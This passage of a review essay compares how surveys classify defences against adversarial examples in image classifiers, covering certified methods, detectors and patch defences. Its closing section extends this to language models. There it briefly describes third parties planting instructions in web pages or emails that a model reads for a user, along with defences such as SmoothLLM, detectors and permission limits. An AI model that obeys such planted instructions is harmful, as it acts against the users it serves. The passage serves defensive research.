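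Adversarial training is even harder to place. Akhtar and Mian define modifying a network as changing its architecture or its parameters during training. Adversarial training changes the parameters, so it fits the second group as well as the first. They discuss it in the first group as a "brute-force" strategy, but describe Mądry and colleagues' version in the second, under "Miscellaneous approaches".

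Leaving the network unchanged does not guarantee safety either. Akhtar and Mian describe early work by Gu and Rigazio, who found that a denoising autoencoder could reduce adversarial noise. However, stacking it with the original network could make the combination even more vulnerable. Someone who chooses an add-on because it is easy to install still has to test it together with the network.

### By when the defence acts

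Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, divide defences into proactive and reactive. Proactive defences make a network more robust before anyone generates adversarial examples. They are adversarial training, "classifier robustifying" (designing more robust architectures) and network distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Reactive defences are applied after the network has been built, and include detection, input reconstruction and network verification. Systems such as MagNet, which both detect and reconstruct, are also listed under combined defences.

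Dividing defences into reactive and proactive helps someone planning research see where the effort went. Yuan and colleagues' summary table lists 16 reactive defences and nine proactive ones. Detectors are the largest group, with ten entries, and according to the survey, Carlini and Wagner had already evaded six of them.

Verification is an odd fit for the reactive category. Yuan and colleagues' main example is Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues that checks trained ReLU networks. It uses a solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The user describes the network as a set of conditions and adds the condition that some allowed change to the input alters the label. If the solver finds that they cannot all hold, no allowed change produces an adversarial example.

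Reluplex can handle some other operations too, because they can be rewritten using ReLU:

$$\max(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + y, \qquad |x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - x.$$

But it was so slow that it worked only for networks with several hundred neurons.

A verifier starts work after the network is built, but its proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Yuan and colleagues give this as their reason for finding verification promising. The word "reactive" does not distinguish between starting after the network is built and starting after an attack. The scheme would also count certified training as proactive, which would put it in a different category from the verifier it depends on.

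The word can also mislead people about detectors and denoisers, because it suggests that the defender responds to the attacker. Under the usual threat model, the defender fixes the detector first, and the attacker then designs an image to get past it.

### By purpose

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) sort defences into three main classes in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. Gradient masking hides the gradients an attacker would follow, robust optimisation trains the network to withstand attacks, and detection identifies adversarial inputs so the classifier can reject them.

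Defensive distillation, by Papernot and colleagues, comes first under gradient masking. It is the form of network distillation that Yuan and colleagues list as proactive. The developer trains the first network with a softened softmax,

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and the temperature $T$ is a large number such as 100. A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. The second network learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, but runs at a temperature of 1 when in use.

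To produce the right probabilities during training, the second network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual. If the correct class's logit would normally exceed the runner-up's by 2, it now exceeds it by 200, and the runner-up's probability is about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. A computer using 32-bit numbers stores that as zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so a simple attack can't use it to find an adversarial input, although Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded.

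Xu, Ma and colleagues define gradient masking as a strategy in which the defender deliberately hides gradient information, but this definition fits several defences in the class poorly. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, for example, were designed to move images back towards normal data, and the useless gradients were a by-product. The subheadings largely follow the three kinds of obfuscated gradients, and in the last one Xu, Ma and colleagues call these methods "not Safe". The class therefore groups defences by how they failed, while the other two classes group them by what their designers were trying to do.

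For readers who want to know which ideas to avoid, this classification may be more helpful than a neutral list. But nobody can tell whether a new denoiser belongs in the class until someone examines its gradients, and labelling Defense-GAN unsafe would hide the fact that it kept some accuracy under attack. The boundary with robust optimisation is also unclear. Xu, Ma and colleagues note that adversarial training with FGSM causes gradient obfuscation, yet classify it as robust optimisation.

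Their treatment of robust optimisation usefully puts adversarial training, which bounds the worst-case loss from below, beside certified training, which bounds the same loss from above. Xu, Ma and colleagues warn that applying adversarial training directly in safety-critical tasks would be irresponsible, since a stronger attack may always turn up.

They divide certificates into upper bounds on the loss and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their example of the second kind, by Hein and Andriushchenko, is

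$$\max_{\epsilon>0}\;\min\left\{\min_{i\neq y}\frac{Z_y(x)-Z_i(x)}{\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\|\nabla Z_y(x')-\nabla Z_i(x')\|},\;\epsilon\right\},$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class and $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The fraction is the margin divided by the steepest slope that the margin has anywhere in that set. If the margin is 0.5 and the steepest slope within a distance of 0.3 is 2, the image is safe up to 0.25. If the steepest slope is only 1, the fraction is 0.5, but the guarantee stops at 0.3 because nobody has checked the slopes further out. The certifier can then try a larger $\epsilon$.

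A local Lipschitz bound, which limits a network's slope only near a given input, can give a larger radius than a global bound if the network is steep only in places. The steepest slope near the input is hard to find, although according to Xu, Ma and colleagues it is easy to calculate for networks with one hidden layer. A network built with a fixed Lipschitz constant doesn't require this search, because its limit on the slope holds everywhere.

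### By technique

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) mainly test defences, but they also briefly classify them into five categories: robust training, input transformation, randomisation, model ensembles and certified defences. They note that a defence can belong to more than one category.

Like Ren and colleagues' list, this classification mixes techniques with a kind of evidence. But in the benchmark's own list of 16 networks, "certified" is added to the name of the technique instead of being a separate category. A network by Wong and colleagues is labelled "(certified) robust training", and a smoothed classifier is labelled "(certified input)" randomisation. Random self-ensemble also has two labels, randomisation and ensemble.

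Sorting defences by technique is helpful if those that work alike also perform alike under attack. Dong and colleagues found some support for this in tests of 15 attacks on the 16 networks, two of which had no defence. Adversarially trained networks were the most robust overall. Randomised defences generally did better than others against black-box attackers who had to learn from the network's outputs, probably because random outputs make it harder to tell which change to the input helped. An operator who expects only such attackers could reasonably consider randomisation, despite its failures against white-box attacks.

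Dong and colleagues also found that the order of two defences could change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps, so they plotted accuracy against both. They count a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps as more resistant than one that falls after 10. This difference matters if each step requires a query, because the operator can limit queries. A white-box attacker may need only seconds for the extra steps, and both defences fail.

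Li, Cheng and colleagues, writing for statisticians in 2021, use four classes: adversarial training, randomisation, projection and detection. Projection covers generative models that move an image towards normal data, such as MagNet and Defense-GAN. It also includes ER-Classifier, developed by some of the same researchers, which does something similar inside the classifier. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of features, and training pushes the distribution of those features towards a chosen one. Projection therefore spans input and feature denoising, which Ren and colleagues treat as separate halves of one branch.

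Randomised smoothing is the only provable method that this scheme covers in detail. Li, Cheng and colleagues present it as an exception among randomised defences, which typically lack a theoretical guarantee. This grouping highlights the use of randomness that smoothing shares with random resizing. The review also explains that the classifier decides whether to abstain by using a binomial test of the most common label's lead over the second most common.

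Suppose the classifier abstains unless the leading label's margin would have at most a 0.1% chance of occurring if both labels were equally likely. If 60 copies are labelled "cat" and 40 "truck", that chance is about 6%, so the classifier abstains. If the split is 70 to 30, the chance is below 0.01%, so it answers "cat".

However, a deterministic verifier doesn't clearly fit any of the four classes. A statistician who relied on this scheme alone might conclude that robustness proofs always involve noise and a small chance of error.

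### By stage

The stages in Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning: From a Perspective of Cybersecurity*, come from the study of advanced persistent threats, which are organised intrusions that may last for years. Security researchers divide such an intrusion into steps, from scouting the target onwards. Zhou and colleagues arrange defences in a similar order:

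1. Robustness certification leaves the attacker no weakness to find.
2. Training-based defences make adversarial examples hard to craft.
3. Purification limits the harm from examples that an attacker has already crafted.
4. Application-specific defences use features of a particular kind of data, such as the way sounds in a recording depend on earlier ones.
5. Detection catches whatever has got through.

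This could be a useful checklist for auditing a system, because it prompts the auditor to ask what happens when each layer fails. But the list is ordered by how early a defence would ideally stop an attack, which differs from the order in which developers work. Certification comes first on the list, although it can only happen after the network has been trained.

The layers may also protect less than their number suggests. An attacker with full knowledge can search for a single perturbation that gets past the denoiser, the classifier and the detector together, rather than defeat them one by one. Yuan and colleagues had already cited evidence that combining several defences does not make a network strong. An auditor would therefore have to test the layers together.

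Some of the placements are doubtful too. Zhou and colleagues say architectural defences need no additional training, but one of their examples changes the loss function, which affects the network only through training. Their certification stage includes CLEVER, which estimates the smallest perturbation an attacker needs. They report Goodfellow's finding that CLEVER's supposed lower bound is incorrect, so CLEVER should not count as a proof. They also say that provable guarantees always work, whatever the type of attack, but these guarantees hold only within the stated threat model.

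*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by stages in the system's life instead. It covers two threats besides adversarial examples. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training so that the network gives a chosen label whenever a particular trigger appears. In a weight attack, someone alters the stored weights of a network already in use.

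| Stage | What the defender has or controls | Threats covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The training data and the architecture | Adversarial examples, backdoors |
| Training | The whole training process | Adversarial examples, backdoors |
| Post-training | A finished network and perhaps some clean data | Backdoors |
| Deployment | The network as installed on a device | Weight attacks |
| Inference | The inputs only | Adversarial examples, backdoors |

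Of the two schemes that sort defences by stage, this one is more practical for an auditor, because different people often control different stages. A company that downloads a trained network cannot check how its creators handled the data, but it can look for a backdoor before installing the network. Wu and colleagues warn that a claim of robustness can cover only some kinds of attack. For example, adversarial training helps against adversarial examples but may do nothing against a backdoor planted in the training data.

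The scheme also draws attention to the choice of architecture, which a developer makes before training any defence. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same training data and algorithm can differ considerably in robustness. The evidence on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, is mixed. Some studies find them more robust than convolutional networks but more easily disturbed by changes confined to a patch of the image, while another finds that they resist such patches well.

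Provable methods have no class in Wu and colleagues' summary table, but they would fit into four of its five stages. A designer chooses a Lipschitz-bounded architecture before training, certified training takes place during the training stage, a verifier checks the trained network, and randomised smoothing runs when the network receives an image. Adding verifiers would also fill a gap at the post-training stage, where the table lists no defences against adversarial examples. But a reader comparing guarantees would have to collect them from four places.

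### Where the provable methods end up

| Work | Year | Principle of division | Top-level classes | Place of provable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 2017 | Timing | Reactive; proactive | Verification only, as a reactive defence |
| Akhtar and Mian | 2018 | What the defender changes | Training or input; network; add-ons | Under "Miscellaneous approaches" to modifying the network |
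| Xu, Ma and colleagues | 2019 | Purpose | Gradient masking; robust optimisation; detection | A subsection of robust optimisation |
| Dong and colleagues | 2019 | Technique | Robust training; input transformation; randomisation; ensembles; certified defences | One of five overlapping categories |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues | 2021 | Technique | Adversarial training; randomisation; projection; detection | Randomised smoothing, under randomisation |
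| Zhou and colleagues | 2022 | Stage of an attack | Certification; training-based; purification; application-specific; detection | The first of five stages |
| Wu and colleagues | 2023 | Stage in the system's life | Pre-training; training; post-training; deployment; inference | No class in the summary table |

None of these works first divides defences by the kind of evidence that supports them. Only Dong and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues give provable methods a top-level class, and both divide the remaining defences by other criteria. Xu, Ma and colleagues clearly distinguish heuristic from provable methods, but mainly for training methods.

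The surveys differ as much in how much space they give to proofs as in where they place them. Akhtar and Mian devote seven sentences to them, two of which describe the guarantee of at most 35% error on MNIST. Dong and colleagues cover the whole category in two sentences, and Zhou and colleagues spend about a page on it. Xu, Ma and colleagues give the most mathematical detail.

*SoK*, the review by Li, Xie and Li, organises the same subject into a tree with several levels. It separates verification from training, then divides verifiers by how reliable their answers are, and then divides the incomplete verifiers by the type of bound they use. This separates methods with quite different limits, such as complete verifiers, interval bounds and randomised smoothing.

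A general survey that treats provable methods as one class tends to attribute the same weakness to all of them. Akhtar and Mian wrote in 2018 that the two provable defences they described were computationally infeasible for larger networks, which was fair for those methods. Zhou and colleagues still concluded in 2022 that certification techniques were too complex and poorly suited to deep networks. Their section on certification covers convex relaxations and exact solvers but omits randomised smoothing, which researchers had been applying to ImageNet since 2018. Dong and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that certified defences could handle ImageNet, so their much shorter account was more accurate on this point.

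There were few provable defences to describe when the early surveys were written. There were more by 2022, but a reader who wants to choose between kinds of guarantee still needs a specialist review such as *SoK*. *SoK* covers little of how heuristic defences differ, so it is not much help in choosing between a denoiser and adversarial training.

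## Where do the classifications disagree, and what do they leave out?

Surveys that classify defences by different principles will put the same defence in different categories. This matters because readers use the categories not only to find defences but also to decide how far to trust them and which attacks to test them with, so a wrong category can mislead readers.

### The same defence under different headings

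Ren and colleagues discuss PixelDP under randomisation, next to random self-ensemble, because both add noise inside the network. They explain that PixelDP's noise limits how much a small perturbation can change the predictions. They also describe a related method based on the Rényi divergence and mention its proof. Yet they begin their section on provable defences by saying that all the defences they discussed earlier are heuristic and supported only by experiments, which is wrong for PixelDP and the Rényi method by their own definition.

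Ren and colleagues mistakenly treat PixelDP as a heuristic defence. They call poor scalability a common problem of most certified defences, with interval bounds as an example, and so miss the best counterexample, since PixelDP had already certified a network on ImageNet. They also write that EOT can compromise most randomised defences in the white-box setting. That is true of random resizing, but no attack can change a PixelDP prediction within a correctly certified radius.

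Randomised smoothing, which grew out of PixelDP, also appears under two headings. Dong and colleagues count it as certified, while Li, Cheng and colleagues list it under randomisation. Both are right, because "certified" refers to the evidence that a defence works and "randomisation" refers to the technique it uses.

Ren and colleagues file the image transformations of Guo and colleagues under random input transformations, whereas Dong and colleagues group such filters with other input transformations, random or not. The second choice is better, because two of the four transformations that Ren and colleagues name, colour rounding and JPEG compression, are not random. Ren and colleagues also file colour rounding under denoising when they discuss Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing, so their survey classifies the same filter in two ways, depending on who proposed it.

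Classifying colour rounding as a random defence leads testers to the wrong attack. Ren and colleagues say that EOT defeated these transformations, but EOT only averages gradients, and those of colour rounding are nearly all zero. A tester who used EOT alone would therefore find rounding perfectly robust. Breaking it requires a substitute gradient, as in BPDA.

The guided denoiser cleans the image, but Ren and colleagues classify it as feature denoising because its training compares features. Salman and colleagues later used denoisers with a similar training goal inside smoothed classifiers, where the whole system has a certificate. A defence that contains such a denoiser can therefore be either heuristic or provable.

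### How labels change in citation

Ren and colleagues' survey does not label the four groups it covers after the provable defences as either heuristic or provable. *Resilience from Diversity* (Jasser and Garibay, 2021) covers most of the survey's groups in nearly the same order, but classifies three of those four (weight-sparse networks, nearest-neighbour defences and Bayesian defences) as provable. It also classifies PixelDP and the Rényi method as heuristic.

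This almost reverses the two labels. Two methods with proofs become heuristic, while Adv-BNN and the nearest-neighbour method DkNN, for which Ren and colleagues report only experiments, become provable. The order of the list may explain the error, since a reader who sees "provable defences" as the last large heading can easily assume that it covers everything after it.

Some papers present attacks as defences. Jasser and Garibay cite Athalye and Carlini's paper as an example of feature denoising, although its attack reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to 0%. Ige, Marfo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Sampling for Fairness Testing in Deep Neural Network*, describe EOT as a randomised defence that attackers can easily compromise. They also write that feature denoising is vulnerable to PGD because it adds only 3% accuracy. However, the 3% was the gain from adding denoising blocks to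 a network that already had over 50% accuracy under PGD, so it does not measure how vulnerable the complete network was.

Ige and colleagues list adversarial training, randomisation and denoising, but no class of provable defences. Their paper is about fairness and covers defences only briefly, so it is weak evidence of how the field as a whole classifies them. But someone who learned the classification from it would not know that provable defences exist.

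### What theory do the unclassified groups have?

Whether "provable" fits these groups depends on what their theory covers. Work on weight sparsity by Yiwen Guo and colleagues starts from linear models, where training on adversarial examples tends to set many weights to zero. If half of the linear cat classifier's 3,072 weights become zero and the rest keep their size of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the score by 0.48 instead of 0.96. This helps only if the classifier can still recognise cats from the remaining pixels.

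The same researchers argue that sparser weights tend to give deep networks a smaller Lipschitz constant, but this tendency does not certify robustness for any particular image. Ren and colleagues also cite work showing that sparse networks are much faster to verify with linear programming, though a proof still requires running the verifier.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the most common label among its $k$ closest training examples. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri studied how its robustness changes as the number of training examples grows. If $k$ stays fixed, robustness falls to zero in regions where the classes overlap. With $k=1$, for instance, an attacker only has to alter a cat image until its nearest training example is a truck, and the nearest truck gets closer as examples are added. If $k$ grows fast enough, the classifier becomes about as robust as the best possible one, but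 the required $k$ is too large for real image datasets.

They therefore proposed deleting training examples that lie close to examples of another class, and then using $k=1$. Against small perturbations on MNIST, this did slightly worse than adversarial training and other defences, but it did better against large ones.

A classifier with $k=1$ also allows a simple certificate, which follows from the triangle inequality. If the nearest cat is at a distance $a$ from the image and the nearest example of any other class is at a distance $b$, no change smaller than

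$$\frac{b-a}{2}$$

can alter the label. With $a=2$ and $b=5$, for example, the image is safe up to 1.5, because after any smaller move that cat is still less than 3.5 away and every truck is more than 3.5 away. This doesn't extend to DkNN, by Papernot and McDaniel, which compares the features in each layer of a deep network instead of the pixels. It treats a prediction as abnormal if those features are far from those of training examples with the same label. Without a bound on how far a perturbation can move the features, the triangle inequality says nothing about allowed changes to the image. "Nearest-neighbour defences" therefore includes some methods that are easy to certify and others that are not.

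The Bayesian group is just as mixed. Besides Adv-BNN, it includes Schott and colleagues' "analysis by synthesis", which models what images of each class look like and chooses the class under which the input is most likely. Ren and colleagues report that, in tests on MNIST, it had the best results against $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks and was slightly worse than adversarial training against $L_\infty$ attacks.

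Consistency checks have the least theory behind them. They suit tasks where the output has many parts, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene. Changing one pixel also affects the labels around it, so an attack can make the system give conflicting answers for neighbouring patches. For speech, a checker can transcribe part of a recording separately and compare the result with the same part of the full transcript. Ren and colleagues report a detection rate above 90% for the speech method. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented it, along with twelve other defences.

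### One list, several questions

Most of these conflicts arise because a single list mixes several criteria. "Input denoising" describes where a defence acts, "adversarial training" when it acts, "randomisation" whether it involves chance, and "provable" what evidence supports it. Every defence can be classified by each criterion, so it can belong under several headings.

The alternative is to answer the questions separately. The table below is this reference's own synthesis, not a scheme from any of the surveys.

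| Defence | What it changes | When it acts | Random in use? | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rounding | Image | In use | No | Attack tests |
| Image quilting | Image | In use | Yes | Attack tests |
| Guided denoiser | Image | In use | No | Attack tests |
| Adversarial training | Weights | Training | No | Attack tests, with proofs for some small networks |
| Adv-BNN | Weights | Both | Yes | Attack tests |
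| PixelDP | Image or features | Both | Yes | Probabilistic proof |

Colour rounding and image quilting come from the same paper, but they now have different entries in the column that shows how to attack them. An attack on rounding needs a substitute gradient, while an attack on quilting must also average over random draws. Adv-BNN and PixelDP both use randomness, but only PixelDP has a proof of robustness.

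The last column can change even when the defence stays the same, as Dathathri and colleagues showed by running a better verifier on the same networks. Strictly speaking, the evidence applies to a particular network, threat model and verifier, so a table of methods can give only the usual case.

Separate questions also help to classify Jasser and Garibay's own defence. It trains ten networks, pushes some of their first-layer weights apart, and picks one network at random for each image. They list "Ensemble Methods" among the paper's keywords but insist in the text that the defence is not an ensemble method, since only one network classifies each image. Either description is defensible. In testing, the attack should raise the average loss over all ten networks, because the attacker knows all of them and the choice among them is random.

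Jasser and Garibay say they generated each attacked image using one randomly chosen network. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 35.84% under PGD and 39.76% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack, so the higher accuracy under AutoAttack suggests that the attacks did not target the whole population of networks. The reported accuracies are therefore probably too high.

Simple lists still have advantages over the table. The table's columns allow 36 combinations, from three places, two times, two answers about randomness and three kinds of evidence, and many would be empty. Someone new to the field will find five families much easier to remember. Filling in the table also requires a judgement about every defence, and the evidence column needs regular updates. Defences in the same family often share weaknesses, so knowing the family is useful when planning an attack.

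Dong and colleagues add "certified" to the name of a technique, which is a reasonable compromise. A survey's list can stay short this way, and readers can still see which entries have a proof.

### Systems that refuse to answer

The classifications also disagree on whether to give a separate class to detectors, which can decline to label an input. Li, Cheng and colleagues make detection one of their four classes. Ren and colleagues have no such class, so they put feature squeezing and MagNet under denoising and DkNN under nearest neighbours. Dong and colleagues have none either, and their benchmark includes no detectors.

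Both heuristic and provable defences include methods that can refuse to label an image. Feature squeezing rejects suspicious images without a proof, while a smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close, as part of its guarantee. Refusals also make defences harder to score. If a system labels 500 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, refuses 300 and mislabels 200, its accuracy is 50% when refusals count as errors, but an attacker who needs a wrong label succeeds only 20% of the time.

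Whether it is enough for a defence to reject adversarial images depends on the application. A face-recognition gate can refer a rejected visitor to a guard, but a self-driving car must keep interpreting the road. Surveys also need to report how often a detector rejects clean images as well as adversarial ones, because a detector could catch every attack by rejecting every image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* describes the best performance of three defences only as "Rejects Adversarial samples" and gives neither rate.

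Detectors that look for unusual inputs are also limited. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Fang and colleagues that such detection is impossible in general if the normal and unusual inputs overlap. Adversarial examples can come from the same distribution as the training data, so these detectors may miss them. The misclassified digits that Defense-GAN's own generator could produce show how this might happen.

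### Adversarial patches

A patch attack changes a small region of the image as much as the attacker likes. It is a practical threat because an attacker can print the patch and stick it on an object. Ren and colleagues describe spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, and altered traffic signs that fooled a classifier more than 80% of the time. But their defence section contains nothing designed specifically for patches.

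Norm-bounded certificates are of little use against an attacker who changes a small square of the image. A square covering 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide and contains 3,072 colour values. If the attacker can change each value over its whole range, the $L_2$ size of the change can reach about 55. The largest radius in the earlier comparison of smoothing methods was 3.

The 2025 survey of vision systems gives patch defences their own class and lists eight of them. This class is defined by the attack, whereas the others covered so far, such as model modification and pre-processing, are defined by what the defender does. It therefore includes defences that use different techniques and are supported by different kinds of evidence. Jedi, for example, looks for regions with unusually high entropy, meaning that their pixel values are hard to predict, and fills them in. The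 survey reports that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average, while PatchCleanser is supported by a proof.

PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a mask and asks an ordinary classifier for a label. It repeats this for a set of mask positions chosen so that at least one mask completely hides any patch of the assumed size. It then decides as follows:

1. If all the masked images get the same label, it returns that label.
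2. If they disagree, it takes each image whose label is in the minority and adds a second mask in every position. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

To certify a clean test image, the verifier checks that the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch. One mask hides it, so at least one masked image gets the correct label, and a unanimous label must be correct. If the labels disagree, a wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the image in which the first mask hides the patch passes the second round. The system therefore returns the correct label whatever the attacker puts in the patch.

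The proof treats the classifier as a black box, as randomised smoothing does, but it is deterministic. With 36 mask positions, certifying one image takes 36 passes through the network with one mask and 630 with two. On ImageNet, the survey gives 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, anywhere in the image. The guarantee does not cover patches too large for the masks to hide.

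PatchGuard, the other certified entry, uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can affect few features. However, the survey's PatchGuard entry mainly describes PatchGuard++, an extension designed to detect the attack. The survey also puts a training method for universal patches in its table of imperceptible attacks instead of the one for patches.

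That table lists 17 defences against imperceptible attacks, and the survey describes none of them as certified. The table includes Parseval networks, whose layers have a limited Lipschitz constant, but gives only an accuracy figure and lists FGSM as the attack. A reader could easily conclude that certification is only for patch attacks. The patch table puts results for certified and heuristic defences in a single "Best Performance" column without marking which figures are guaranteed.

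### Attacks the designer did not expect

Most taxonomies classify defences without saying which attacks each one was built for. Ren and colleagues write that adversarial training with PGD protects only against $L_\infty$ attacks and leaves networks vulnerable to attacks in other norms. Dong and colleagues conclude that the robustness of adversarially trained networks can carry over to threat models outside their training. Both can be right, because such a network may resist an $L_2$ attack better than an undefended one and still fail on many images. The disagreement is partly about whether to compare the network with other networks or with the protection a user needs.

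There may be no single best decision boundary for all norms. Ren and colleagues cite a proof by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell that the best boundaries for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ can differ. Their example uses two classes on concentric spheres. In two dimensions, if the spheres are circles of radius 1 and 3, the best $L_2$ boundary is a circle of radius 2, which is a distance of 1 from each class.

At the point $(2,0)$ on that boundary, the inner circle is also at an $L_\infty$ distance of 1. But the outer circle is only about 0.87 away, because an $L_\infty$ attacker can change both coordinates by that amount and reach $(2.87, 0.87)$. The best $L_\infty$ boundary therefore bends inwards at this point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that the difference grows with the number of extra dimensions around the data. Images have many such dimensions if they lie on a thin surface in the space of all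 pixel arrays.

Designers can also change the set of allowed perturbations. Li, Cheng and colleagues mention work that measures a perturbation by how far brightness has to move across the image, and a proposal to learn the set based on human perception. Both approaches make the set more realistic, but the defence still depends on the attacker staying within it.

Some attacks have no starting image, so there is nothing to measure a distance from. Song and colleagues used a generative model to create pictures of one class that a classifier assigned to another. Other attackers don't compute perturbations. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, including with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. None of the five families of defences was designed for a person in a mask, and a certificate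 for perturbations of up to 8/255 doesn't cover that case.

### Language and vision-language models

The 2025 survey of vision systems mentions ChatGPT in its introduction but covers only image classification and object detection. Only one of the other ten surveys in its comparison covers object detection.

Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive and generative ones, with a separate taxonomy of attacks for each. Predictive systems include the classifiers described so far. Generative systems include language models, which write text in response to a prompt. The attacker may be the user or a third party who puts instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user.

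The image definitions don't transfer easily. Text consists of separate symbols, so there is no natural equivalent of changing every pixel by 8/255, and replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. There may also be many acceptable answers to a prompt, which makes "the prediction did not change" a poor definition of success. Vassilev and colleagues organise most defences against hostile prompts by when developers apply them: during training, evaluation or deployment. Several still resemble the older families:

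| Defence for classifiers | Nearest equivalent for language models | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Safety training and adversarial training | Current models remain highly vulnerable |
| Input denoising | Paraphrasing the prompt or splitting it into different units | May be expensive or reduce performance |
| Randomised smoothing | SmoothLLM, which combines answers to several randomly altered prompts | Requires more queries and may reduce quality |
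| Detection | Separate models that flag harmful inputs or outputs | Attackers can target them, and they may fail together with the main model |

SmoothLLM resembles randomised smoothing but is not provable in the same sense. Cohen and colleagues' radius holds for Gaussian noise on a list of numbers and a vote among fixed labels, and altered prompts meet neither condition. The testing problem is the same as for image classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

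Other measures have no close equivalent in the image taxonomies. Operators can monitor use, limit the number of queries and ban malicious users. They can also assume that the model will sometimes produce harmful output and restrict what that output can do. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several language models with different permissions, or letting a model access untrusted data only through a well-defined interface.

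Restricting permissions can provide a guarantee without any analysis of the network. If the surrounding software prevents a model that reads incoming email from sending any, no message can make it forward the inbox, though it may still write a misleading summary. This guarantee covers the system's actions, whereas a classifier's certificate covers its output. A taxonomy that includes only changes to models and inputs would leave out this kind of defence.

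Vision-language models need both kinds of defence, since an attacker can use either the picture or the text of the question. For the picture, adversarial training of the image encoder still makes sense, and a Lipschitz bound could limit how much the encoder's output changes. But the language model then turns that output into sentences, and a small change in the output does not guarantee a small change in their meaning.
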